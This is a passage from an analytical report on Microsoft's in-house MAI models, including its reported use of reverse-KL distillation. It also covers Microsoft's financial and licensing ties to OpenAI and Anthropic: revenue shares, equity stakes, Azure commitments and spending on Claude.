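Bouchard (2026) points out in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* that this claim is narrower than "no synthetic data". Later stages of training used computer-generated tasks, and Microsoft AI used distillation between its own models. It trained separate specialist models in science and maths, in agent work, and in helpfulness and safety, then used their output to train a single model.

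Nadella gave Stratechery a different account shortly after his keynote at the same June conference. He said Microsoft avoids distillation during its own hill-climbing but uses it "at the very end". He attributed some of the performance gains to "RKLD", with more reinforcement learning on top. He connected this to Microsoft's access to OpenAI's intellectual property under a licence that runs until 2032.

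Nadella expanded RKLD as "reverse knowledge distillation", which leaves the L unexplained. The letters most likely stand for reverse-KL distillation, although Nadella didn't mention KL. KL is the standard abbreviation for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and reverse KL is a well-known objective for distillation.

Suppose that for a given prompt, the teacher gives each possible answer y the probability T(y), and the student gives it S(y). There are two ways to measure the gap:

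forward KL = Σ T(y) × log [T(y) ÷ S(y)]

reverse KL = Σ S(y) × log [S(y) ÷ T(y)]

The sum covers all possible answers, and training tries to make the result small. Forward KL heavily penalizes a student for missing answers that the teacher often gives. Reverse KL heavily penalizes it for giving answers that the teacher considers unlikely. The difference matters when the student is too small to copy everything. In this invented example, two Excel formulas are correct and one is wrong:

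| | Correct formula A | Correct formula B | Wrong formula | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 49% | 2% | – | – |
| Focused student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Scattered student | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.90 |

Forward KL favors the scattered student because it covers both of the teacher's usual answers, even though it is wrong 40% of the time. Reverse KL favors the focused student, which has learned one good method and uses it consistently. For a small model that has to be reliable in Excel, the focused student is clearly better.

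The student generates an answer, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token. This is much easier for a company that can run the teacher itself, and simpler if both models divide text into the same tokens. MAI-Thinking-1 divides text with a tokenizer from OpenAI. This choice doesn't show that any distillation took place, and Microsoft AI says it chose the tokenizer to fit its existing tools.

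The two executives' statements can both be true if they are about different models. Microsoft could train and release its MAI models without OpenAI's help, then make separate versions for its own products and improve those with OpenAI's models. Nadella's account fits this fairly well. He described a line of models that Microsoft controls from end to end, with OpenAI's technology used afterwards, but he didn't say which models it had been used on. Microsoft AI says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1-Flash without third-party distillation. Its July post on the Excel version doesn't mention distillation.

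If Microsoft used reverse-KL distillation from OpenAI to train the models it released in June, the statements would conflict, unless Microsoft doesn't count OpenAI as another lab or a third party, which would be a strange use of those words.

Some other steps are unclear. The model card says MAI-Code-1-Flash started from a partly trained version of MAI-Thinking-1, which is about seven times larger, but doesn't explain how Microsoft AI made the model smaller. It also doesn't name the model that generated the 2 million synthetic tasks.

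Microsoft has a good reason to want a teacher model. Bouchard argues that starting without one made training less stable and more expensive. The resulting model, MAI-Thinking-1, was respectable but behind the frontier. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) placed it roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model. In Microsoft's blind comparisons, human raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, but preferred Claude Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1 by 52% to 43%.

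### Where a small model falls short

Hill-climbing works less well for rare requests because it depends on tests and feedback. Thousands of people ask Copilot to total a column, so Microsoft can quickly see whether a new model does it well. If only a few people a month ask for a particular kind of actuarial table, a model could get it wrong for a long time before anyone at Microsoft noticed.

Problems that look familiar but need a different method are another difficulty. In Microsoft AI's test of 186 trick questions, MAI-Code-1-Flash reached an adjusted accuracy of 85.8% overall but stayed below 50% on "Einstellung traps", where a well-known method seems to fit but doesn't. Building an Excel calculator for a loan with an interest-only first year is a similar problem, because it looks like an ordinary loan calculation but the usual formula gives the wrong payment.

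Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%, and neither can correct a mistake. They would complete a five-step job 95% and 86% of the time, a difference users might not notice. On a 50-step job, the rates would be 61% and 22%. Real agents can recover from some errors, so the gap should be smaller, but it still grows with the length of the job.

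MAI-Code-2, the model for long-running agent work, may narrow that gap, though it isn't clear by how much. According to TrustList, Microsoft says it hasn't yet tuned the model for very long agent tasks or fundamental science.

Meanwhile, frontier models keep improving. Morph's *Best AI Model for Coding (September 2026)* (2026) collects developers' own results on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A version of GPT-5.6, the model family that Microsoft AI matched on common Excel tasks in July, scored 37.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Small differences mean little because the developers chose their own settings, but these differences are large.

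Such gains don't automatically make the Excel model obsolete. Once a model can total a column correctly, a smarter one can't do it any better. Smith (2026), in *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models*, describes a similar bet by Microsoft that development teams need affordable models for particular tasks more than frontier performance on every job. The risk for Microsoft is that people ask for more as models improve. If Excel users start routinely requesting whole financial models, Microsoft will have to train its small model to build them or keep sending those requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

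## What still ties Microsoft and OpenAI together?

Microsoft relies on OpenAI for models, but most of the money between the two companies now goes from OpenAI to Microsoft. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of the total. That was more than Microsoft's revenue from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices.

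Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, has a licence to use its technology, receives a percentage of its sales, and sells it computing capacity. Using MAI models in Excel slightly reduces Microsoft's need for the licence but has almost no effect on the other three ties.

### Two new agreements in six months

The current terms come from agreements the companies signed in October 2025 and April 2026. The October agreement allowed OpenAI to become a for-profit business. Microsoft received a 27% stake, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud business.

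The October agreement also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any models that come after AGI. It let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies, according to CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*. Suleyman announced his superintelligence team the following month.

The old bar on AGI hadn't stopped Microsoft from training models, since it was already testing early MAI models in Copilot in March 2025. The old deal would probably also have allowed a small model for common Excel tasks, which is far from AGI. But Microsoft AI made its small programming model from a partly trained version of MAI-Thinking-1, and it would have had less reason to build that larger model if it couldn't try to build frontier models.

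The April agreement followed a dispute about Amazon. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to add $100 billion to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS also became the only outside cloud provider that could distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents. At the time, Microsoft had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and it was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited by Quartz.

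Instead of suing, Microsoft amended its agreement with OpenAI in April. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud, so the amendment mostly approved what was already happening. In return for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, and the payments it receives from OpenAI no longer depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI.

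| Term | After October 2025 | Since 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence | Through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A percentage of sales, with AGI as a possible end point | The same percentage through 2030, whatever happens with AGI, up to a maximum total |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A revenue share | No revenue share |
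| Sales through other clouds | Restricted by Microsoft's exclusive rights | Allowed for all products, though Azure normally gets them first |
| Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI | Allowed | Allowed |

### A quarter of OpenAI

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has shrunk since October 2025. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US financial regulator, puts the stake at about 25% in the year to June 2026. The percentage fell as OpenAI restructured and raised money from other investors.

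CRN, citing the New York Times, put the value of Microsoft's 27% stake at more than $135 billion, which values OpenAI at about $500 billion. Nadella has since said that OpenAI might go public and be worth a trillion dollars. A 25% stake would then be worth $250 billion, although selling new shares to the public would reduce Microsoft's percentage again.

Microsoft has committed $13.0 billion to OpenAI and had paid $11.9 billion of it by the end of June. Most news stories give the $13.0 billion as the amount invested.

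Microsoft's accounts value its OpenAI stake at what Microsoft would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value, not at the stake's market value. Microsoft records changes in that amount as a profit or loss. In June 2026, all of Microsoft's equity-method investments, including OpenAI, stood at just $12.0 billion.

This can produce large profits without Microsoft receiving any cash. Suppose Microsoft owns 27% of a company with net assets of $10 billion, a share worth $2.7 billion on paper. New investors then put in $40 billion, and Microsoft's stake falls to 25%. It now has a quarter of $50 billion, or $12.5 billion, a gain of $9.8 billion. The real calculation is more complicated because Microsoft's rights in a liquidation differ from its percentage of ownership. But a "dilution gain" of this kind accounts for most of the $6.5 billion gain that Microsoft recorded on OpenAI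 in the year to June 2026, after a loss of $4.8 billion the year before.

The effect has since become small. According to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release, OpenAI added $207 million to net income in the quarter to September, after reducing it by $3.1 billion a year earlier. Microsoft reports its profits with and without these amounts, so investors can see how the rest of the business is doing.

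### What the licence allows

OpenAI (2026) says the licence covers its intellectual property "for models and products through 2032". For Copilot, the main benefit is that Microsoft can run GPT models on its own computers. As mentioned earlier, The Information reported that Microsoft pays only for the computing power.

Microsoft can also work on OpenAI's technology itself. Two days after the April agreement, it told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products' test results and lower the cost of running them. Its examples were Copilot's multi-step search of a company's information and Researcher, which now reasons more for complex requests. Microsoft said these changes had made the products faster and more accurate.

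This gives Microsoft a way to cut costs besides switching from GPT to MAI. If an Excel request costs too much on a GPT model, Microsoft could send it to an MAI model or try to make the GPT model cheaper to run. Each saving on GPT makes MAI a little less necessary. An ordinary OpenAI customer has far fewer ways to lower these costs.

Copilot can still use the same models as before, even though Microsoft has lost exclusivity. The loss matters more to Azure, because a business that wants GPT can now get it from Amazon or Google. OpenAI's products still come to Azure first, unless Microsoft can't support what they need and chooses not to.

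### The revenue share and its cap

OpenAI pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue. The companies haven't published the percentage, but Quartz reported that a person with knowledge of the deal told CNBC it was still 20%. The payments continue through 2030 unless they reach a maximum total first, which the companies haven't published either.

The cap limits how much Microsoft gains from OpenAI's growth through the revenue share. If the cap were $40 billion, OpenAI would reach it after $200 billion of sales at the 20% rate. If OpenAI were certain to sell more than that by the end of 2030, Microsoft would receive $40 billion in any case, and extra sales would only bring the money in sooner. So the better OpenAI does, the more the revenue share resembles a fixed debt. Microsoft would then benefit from further growth mainly through its stake in OpenAI and through Azure.

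### OpenAI as a cloud customer

The $10 billion for July to September includes the revenue share as well as OpenAI's Azure bill, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published the split between the two. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) also says the details of this revenue are unclear.

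As a rough illustration of the split, if OpenAI had sales of $10 billion in the quarter, a 20% share would be $2 billion, and the other $8 billion would be mostly Azure services. Azure's revenue that quarter was $33.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*), so OpenAI would account for about a quarter of it. At $8 billion a quarter, OpenAI would take nearly eight years to spend $250 billion.

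OpenAI has quickly become a more important customer for Microsoft. It brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, or about $6 billion a quarter on average. Microsoft's filing for the first three months of 2026 stated that no customer had accounted for more than 10% of its revenue, but OpenAI had passed that mark by September.

OpenAI matters even more to Microsoft's future sales. At the end of 2025, Microsoft had a backlog of $625 billion in cloud orders, Foley writes, and 45% of it, or about $281 billion, came from OpenAI. According to Foley, that share worried some market watchers who have been cautious about OpenAI's plans to become profitable. The backlog had reached $677 billion by September.

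OpenAI already owed Microsoft $7.2 billion of the money at the end of September, up from $6.0 billion in June. That's about two months of revenue at the current rate, which is within normal payment terms for a large customer and isn't by itself a sign of trouble.

Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported on an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributed around 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI. The exact figure depends on what counts as AI revenue, but it is consistent with the other numbers. MAI models can do little to reduce this kind of dependence, because even if Copilot stopped using GPT, Microsoft would still have built data centres for OpenAI, which may not be able to pay for them.

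Nadella has tried to limit the risk. He told Stratechery in June that a cloud company can't have an order book made up of a few AI developers, or "in fact, one model company", and that he hadn't wanted to give all of Microsoft's computing capacity to a single customer. He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to build more of their own data centres over time. But OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue rose after he said this.

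### What happens when an MAI model takes over a request

Suppose an accountant asks Copilot in Excel for the loan calculator from the start of this report. In the spring, a GPT model would have built it, but now an MAI model would. The accountant's employer pays Microsoft the same subscription either way.

Microsoft almost certainly owed OpenAI nothing for the GPT version. Its revenue-share payments had ended in April, and The Information's reporting suggests no per-request fee replaced them. The full contract isn't public, so Microsoft could still be paying a fixed fee for the licence. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't list one, and such a fee wouldn't fall when one request moved to another model.

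A year earlier, Microsoft was still paying OpenAI a revenue share, though it is unclear from the April announcement which sales counted. If Copilot sales did, Microsoft may have had a stronger reason to replace GPT then, but it didn't yet have a model that could do the job. The revenue share had ended by the time the MAI model was ready for Excel.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft don't change either, because they are a percentage of OpenAI's sales and the accountant's Copilot subscription is Microsoft's sale. The request also doesn't affect OpenAI's Azure bill, since Microsoft was running the GPT model for its own product.

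Switching to MAI models does change how Microsoft uses its chips. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft divides its computing capacity among Azure customers, its own applications and research, and doesn't have enough for all three. It has refused to rent chips to new AI laboratories for this reason. If an MAI model needs less computation than the GPT model it replaces, Microsoft can use the freed capacity for another Copilot request, for training the next MAI model, or for a paying customer, possibly OpenAI.

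At the volume Bloomberg reported in July, the capacity involved is tiny. It would start to matter if MAI models took over a large part of Copilot's work. Stratechery's interviewer recalled that Azure's results in January were about 0.1% below expectations after Microsoft gave more capacity to its own applications and research. When capacity is this tight, Microsoft can sell whatever Copilot doesn't need.

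OpenAI loses hardly any direct income from the change, but it does lose some bargaining power. It can ask for a lot in the next negotiation as long as Copilot's agents can't work without GPT, but it will have to accept less if MAI models can do most of the work. OpenAI will also find it harder to present GPT as the model that office software depends on, although Microsoft had already weakened that claim by adding Claude in 2025.

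### Owning part of a competitor

OpenAI stands to lose more when a business chooses Copilot over ChatGPT than when Microsoft uses MAI instead of GPT in Copilot. The table shows who would receive $100 of a customer's spending, before computing costs. It assumes that the 20% share applies to all of OpenAI's sales, that OpenAI hasn't reached the cap, and that the unpublished parts of the contract contain no other fees.

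| What the customer buys | OpenAI receives | Microsoft receives |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, with GPT answering | $0 | $100 |
| Copilot, with MAI answering | $0 | $100 |
| A GPT model through Microsoft's Foundry | $0 | $100 |
| ChatGPT or a GPT model directly from OpenAI | $80 | $20, plus any Azure services OpenAI uses |

The first two rows are the same, so the July change matters much less to OpenAI than the headlines suggested. The last two rows show why OpenAI has a strong reason to sell directly to businesses, which it has been trying to do. Quartz reports that OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, complained in an internal memo in April that the original partnership had limited the company's ability to reach business customers.

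OpenAI's growth can help or hurt Microsoft, depending on where the customers come from. If OpenAI wins a customer from Google, Microsoft gets a share of the sale, probably some Azure revenue, and a slightly more valuable stake in OpenAI. Suppose instead that a customer moves $100 of spending from Copilot to OpenAI. Microsoft loses the $100 sale and gets $20 back as its share of OpenAI's. If OpenAI also spends $40 of the money on Azure and keeps $10 as profit, Microsoft ends up with $60 of sales, and its quarter of the profit is worth $2.50. Owning part of OpenAI reduces the loss, but Microsoft would still rather keep the customer.

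The same conflict affects how Microsoft allocates its chips. Renting them to OpenAI brings in revenue now, but OpenAI may use them to run ChatGPT for companies that could have bought Copilot. If Microsoft keeps the chips to improve Copilot or train MAI models, investors may complain that Azure is growing too slowly.

Stratechery's interviewer asked Nadella how long he had been torn between acting as an operator and acting as an investor. "At the end of the day, we are an operating company," he answered, and he called the investment in OpenAI "more of an accident". When the interviewer objected that Microsoft's shareholders are investors, Nadella said he was glad about the result for them. He compared OpenAI with SAP, the business-software company with which Microsoft developed its SQL Server database. Both companies succeeded, and Microsoft went on to other things.

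His record mostly supports this answer. A company that cared most about the value of its OpenAI shares probably would not have put Claude into Copilot or set up a lab to compete with GPT. Microsoft's original aims in 2019 were to get technology for its products and a large customer for Azure, although "accident" seems a poor description of a $13 billion commitment.

The SAP comparison is weaker. Nadella also said that "every day OpenAI does well, Microsoft does well", but this is true only when OpenAI's success doesn't take business from Copilot. As OpenAI sells more to businesses, the two companies will compete for the same budgets more often.

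### The 2032 deadline

The revenue share ends after 2030, or earlier if OpenAI reaches the cap, and the licence ends after 2032. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has no end date, and OpenAI could keep spending on Azure for as long as it needs the capacity.

Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft had "five years" of access to OpenAI's technology left. If "through 2032" means until the end of that year, Microsoft had closer to six and a half years left at the time, so he may have been rounding down.

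After that, Microsoft could negotiate a new licence, buy GPT at the prices other customers pay, or do without it. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether Microsoft may keep running the models it received before the deadline. If it can't, every Copilot request that still uses GPT could cost Microsoft much more, because it would be paying OpenAI's price instead of only the cost of computing. Microsoft would also no longer be able to use OpenAI's models to help train its own.

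This gives Microsoft a reason to build MAI, but not much reason to hurry. In November 2025, Suleyman allowed two years for producing frontier models. Even if he needs four, he will finish in late 2029, with three years left. OpenAI now sells through any cloud, so Microsoft is unlikely to lose access to GPT altogether in 2033, and the risk is mostly about price.

Microsoft still has good reasons to start early. It has to match the models of 2032, which will be far better than today's, and each new MAI model depends on what the lab learned from the last one. Moving each product to a different model also takes time. If Microsoft waited until 2031 to start, it would be negotiating with OpenAI before it had anything to fall back on.

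MAI could be worth the money even if GPT remains the better model. For example, if OpenAI asked for $10 billion a year to renew the licence and MAI could handle 80% of Copilot's requests, Microsoft would need GPT only for the other 20% and could refuse to pay for more. Similarly, David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, says that under the April agreement Microsoft can now choose the best models to offer, while OpenAI needs to have the best ones to attract cloud companies.

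The date may also change. The companies rewrote their agreement twice in six months, and in April Microsoft gave up exclusivity that was supposed to last until AGI. They could extend the licence long before 2032, or replace it in another deal. Microsoft will get better terms if its own models already handle much of Copilot's work when any new talks begin.

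## What does Microsoft buy from Anthropic, and can it stop?

Microsoft pays Anthropic for Claude based on usage. It has no arrangement with Anthropic comparable to its OpenAI licence, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*. If Claude builds the accountant's loan calculator, Microsoft pays Anthropic for the tokens, a charge it avoids by using GPT or MAI.

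Without a licence, Microsoft presumably also can't rework Claude to make it cheaper to run, or keep running it if Anthropic takes it away.

### The size of the bill

In January 2026, The Information reported that Microsoft was on pace to spend nearly $500 million a year on Anthropic's models for its own products, making it one of Anthropic's top customers. The figure came from one person with direct knowledge, and a follow-up article in The Information put it at more than $500 million. The Decoder's *Despite OpenAI partnership, Microsoft is one of Anthropic's biggest customers* says the money paid for Claude in GitHub Copilot and Office, and suggests that Microsoft also wanted a stronger bargaining position with OpenAI.

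According to Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares to the public, two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of its 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, or about $550 million each. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that some investors had earlier guessed that Anthropic's two largest customers were Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Cursor, a rival programming tool.

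The $550 million is a poor match for The Information's figure of $500 million a year, which was Microsoft's rate of spending around the end of 2025. If Microsoft's use of Claude grew during the year, its total for 2025 would have been less than $500 million, and GitHub Copilot would have been only part of that. Either GitHub Copilot wasn't one of the two customers, or The Information's figure was too low.

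Neither company appears to have published how much Microsoft is paying Anthropic in 2026. It is probably well over $500 million by now, since Microsoft has put Claude into more products and demand for Claude has grown sharply. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, nearly four times its revenue for all of 2025.

That growth has also made Microsoft less important to Anthropic, so a threat to stop buying Claude would worry Anthropic much less than it would have a year ago. In 2025, $500 million would have been about 11% of Anthropic's revenue. Even if Microsoft now pays $2 billion a year, that is only about 3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

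### What Anthropic owes Microsoft

In the two companies' main deal, made on 18 November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic at the same time.

Anthropic's Azure commitment has since grown by more than half. The minimum in Anthropic's final prospectus is $47.2 billion through June 2033 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Adding it Up*), over a period that began in November 2026 (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Spread evenly, that is about $7 billion a year, or 14 times what Microsoft was paying for Claude in January. Microsoft takes in more than that from OpenAI in a single quarter.

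Anthropic owes the minimum even if it doesn't need the capacity. Unless Microsoft breaches the contract, Anthropic can cancel only the blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Microsoft may well deliver some capacity late, because it told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were behind schedule. Anthropic's ability to pay is less of a worry. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected to keep about $117 billion more from its share sale.

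Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's computing bills are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. Most of its large customers have no long-term contract. Microsoft's contract isn't public, but if it is like most of the others, Microsoft could stop buying Claude at any time and still collect the $47.2 billion.

Microsoft also earns money by selling Claude to Azure customers. The Decoder reported that Microsoft told its Azure sales staff to count these sales towards their quotas, which is unusual for another company's product. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

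Microsoft's fee on these sales isn't known. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. The table assumes Microsoft keeps the same percentage and shows how $100 of a customer's spending would be divided, before computing costs.

| What the customer buys | Anthropic receives | Microsoft receives |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, with MAI answering | $0 | $100 |
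| Copilot, with Claude answering | Its charge for the tokens | $100 minus that charge |
| Claude through Microsoft's Foundry | $84 | $16 |
| Claude directly from Anthropic | $100 | $0, plus any Azure services Anthropic uses |

Microsoft therefore has good reason to promote Claude in Foundry while replacing it in Copilot. Foundry customers pay for Claude and Microsoft takes a cut, but Microsoft pays for Claude in Copilot out of its own revenue.

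Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It adds that the three can see its pricing and commercial terms on their platforms. That information would be useful to Microsoft as it tries to sell MAI models as a cheaper alternative to Claude.

### How much of Anthropic does Microsoft own?

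Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. Seven companies, including Microsoft, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale that closed the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Microsoft bought 12,048,192 shares for $1.0 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Those shares were worth $1.17 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). The price fell to $88.91 on the second day, reducing their value to $1.07 billion.

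Microsoft's whole stake is larger, but its size isn't public. Microsoft already owned shares in October, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Microsoft's own filings don't show the size of the stake either. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 financial ties. Both sides named only four of these, and Microsoft's wasn't one of the four.

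The November 2025 deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion, according to Caproasia. If Microsoft invested the full $5 billion at that valuation, it bought about 1.4% of the company. At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has yet to issue, so that stake would be worth at most roughly $21 billion. The real figure must be lower, because Anthropic has issued many new shares since the deal and Microsoft may not have invested the full amount. The $1.0 billion purchase may also have been part of the promised $5 billion.

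Microsoft's stake in Anthropic was worth between $1 billion and $22 billion at the offering price. Even the top of that range is about a sixth of what its OpenAI stake was worth in October 2025.

Microsoft's shares in Anthropic give it no say in what Anthropic charges or which models it offers. They are Class N shares, which carry no vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon and Google also hold non-voting shares, but they own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic and have sold it far more computing capacity than Microsoft has.

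Microsoft's stake in Anthropic isn't much of a reason to keep buying Claude either. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic is worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If Microsoft cancelled $500 million a year of purchases and Anthropic's value fell in proportion, Anthropic would be worth about $11 billion less. A shareholder with 1.4% would lose about $150 million once, while Microsoft would save $500 million every year, minus the cost of running the replacement.

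### Where Claude would be hard to remove

In Excel and the Researcher agent, Claude is one of at least two models users can choose. GPT models ran both products before Microsoft added Claude, so both would still work without it, though removing it would upset the people who prefer it.

Claude matters more in GitHub Copilot, which has offered it since 2024. When Stratechery asked Nadella how GitHub Copilot had lost its early lead, he credited Anthropic with changing the market. "Anthropic showed up with a model", he said, and an approach in which the model works through a programming task in a loop instead of just completing lines of code. A programmer who wants Claude can get it from Anthropic or Cursor, so if Microsoft dropped Claude, it could lose the whole subscription. Nadella also said his favourite GitHub Copilot feature was "rubber duck", which uses one model to check another's work.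 Such checks are probably more useful when the models come from different companies, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Copilot Cowork is the product most closely tied to Anthropic. It carries out long office tasks in the background and began as a version of Anthropic's Cowork. Anthropic's version runs on the user's computer, while Microsoft's runs in the cloud with a company's permissions and controls. Stratechery's interviewer saw Copilot Cowork as the main attraction of Microsoft 365 E7, a bundle that he said costs about twice as much as the previous one. He suggested that Claude might not be easy to replace in Copilot Cowork.

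Nadella disagreed, saying that Cowork used the same multi-model harness as GitHub Copilot and that the version he was using was "already mostly defaulted GPT". The interviewer accepted the correction, but after checking, he added a note that Cowork's FAQ still named Anthropic's models. He had found no documentation on using it with any others.

Both could have been right in June. Nadella was talking about the version of Cowork on his own computer, which may have been newer than the one customers had. Microsoft didn't make Cowork generally available until 16 June, about two weeks after the interview, and its roadmap entry for the launch doesn't name the models.

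It is unclear which models Cowork customers can use now. The Information's later report that Copilot's agent mode had come to rely more on OpenAI suggests Microsoft was moving in the direction Nadella described. But the report was about longer tasks in Office, and Microsoft could have changed the models there without changing Cowork. If Cowork still depends on Claude, Microsoft can't stop buying from Anthropic without withdrawing or rebuilding one of its newest products.

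### Suleyman's plan to eliminate the cost

In the week of the Build conference, Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft paid Anthropic a lot of money and that the goal was to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost". The Next Web reported that he called Anthropic "extremely expensive" and said many people at Microsoft were spending millions of dollars on tokens.

Microsoft was already cutting back its internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In December 2025 it had given employees access to the tool and encouraged designers and project managers to try it as well as developers. Claude Code became very popular, but about six months later Microsoft told staff to move to its own GitHub Copilot CLI, a similar command-line tool, by the end of June. Windows Central, in *Microsoft’s own data suggests AI is more expensive than hiring humans*, took this as a sign that the company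 was struggling to justify the cost.

The change may have saved less than it appears, because employees who switched from Claude Code to GitHub Copilot could still use Claude there, and Microsoft would still owe Anthropic for the tokens. But the switch gave Microsoft control of the harness, the software through which programmers use the model, so it could limit use or send easier requests to a cheaper model. Microsoft also got thousands of its own programmers to test Copilot, which it sells.

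Microsoft had no model good enough to replace Claude completely when Suleyman announced his goal. MAI-Thinking-1 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on one widely used coding benchmark, but Anthropic had already released two more advanced models, which Suleyman acknowledged gave it a lead of several months. Microsoft had added one of Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, to Microsoft 365 Copilot on 28 May, five days before it presented MAI-Thinking-1.

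Since then, Microsoft has added four more Claude models to Microsoft 365 Copilot, and GitHub was selling access to a fifth, Claude Fable 5.2, by late November. Microsoft therefore doesn't seem to be preparing to drop Anthropic, but its Anthropic bill could still fall if Copilot's Auto mode sent most requests to MAI or GPT.

Getting close to zero would be much harder. Suppose a router moves 90% of Claude's requests to an MAI model and leaves Claude the hardest 10%. If each hard request uses five times as many tokens as an ordinary one, the hard requests account for 36% of all the tokens, so Microsoft's bill for Claude would fall by only 64%. Any growth in the number of hard requests would reduce the savings.

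Nadella's promise to customers also conflicts with Suleyman's goal if both are taken literally, because Microsoft can't offer Claude in every product and pay Anthropic nothing. Nadella told Stratechery, "Every product of ours, you'll have both Anthropic and OpenAI models", along with Microsoft's own and any that customers bring.

Microsoft could instead charge customers for Claude, as GitHub already does, which seems more realistic than eliminating it. If Office customers also paid extra for Claude, Microsoft would still pay Anthropic but wouldn't have to cover that from its own share of the subscription. Suleyman could then claim success for the requests where Microsoft chooses the model, and Nadella could keep his promise to people who want to choose for themselves.

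### The June 2026 withdrawal

Microsoft could also lose access to Claude for reasons unrelated to cost. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. These were most likely Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had announced just before the order. Both models returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis by the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

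Microsoft 365 Copilot customers don't seem to have lost anything they were already using. Microsoft's roadmap has no entry for either model, and the first Fable model it lists is Fable 5.1, on 1 September. If the order applied only to Anthropic's two most advanced models, it didn't cover Opus 4.8, the newest Claude in Copilot at the time. Microsoft launched Cowork four days after the order. If the FAQ was right that Cowork ran on Anthropic's models, older ones must have been enough to run it.

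The order may have made customers wait longer for a better model. Microsoft often adds new Claude models to Copilot quickly, and without the order it might have added Fable 5 in June. But Microsoft hadn't announced the model for Copilot in the few days between its release and its withdrawal. Price or unfinished testing could explain the delay just as well.

Developers had more to lose, since those who use GitHub Copilot or Foundry often want the most capable model. If either service offered Fable 5 from its launch, developers would have had it for a few days and then lost it for nearly three weeks. Anyone who had adapted a program to the new model would have had to switch back.

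An order covering every Claude model would have been far more serious. Excel and Researcher could have switched to GPT, but Cowork might have stopped working, and Foundry customers would have had to move their own software to another model. Microsoft's MAI models could have done little to help, because the company had announced its first reasoning model only ten days earlier.

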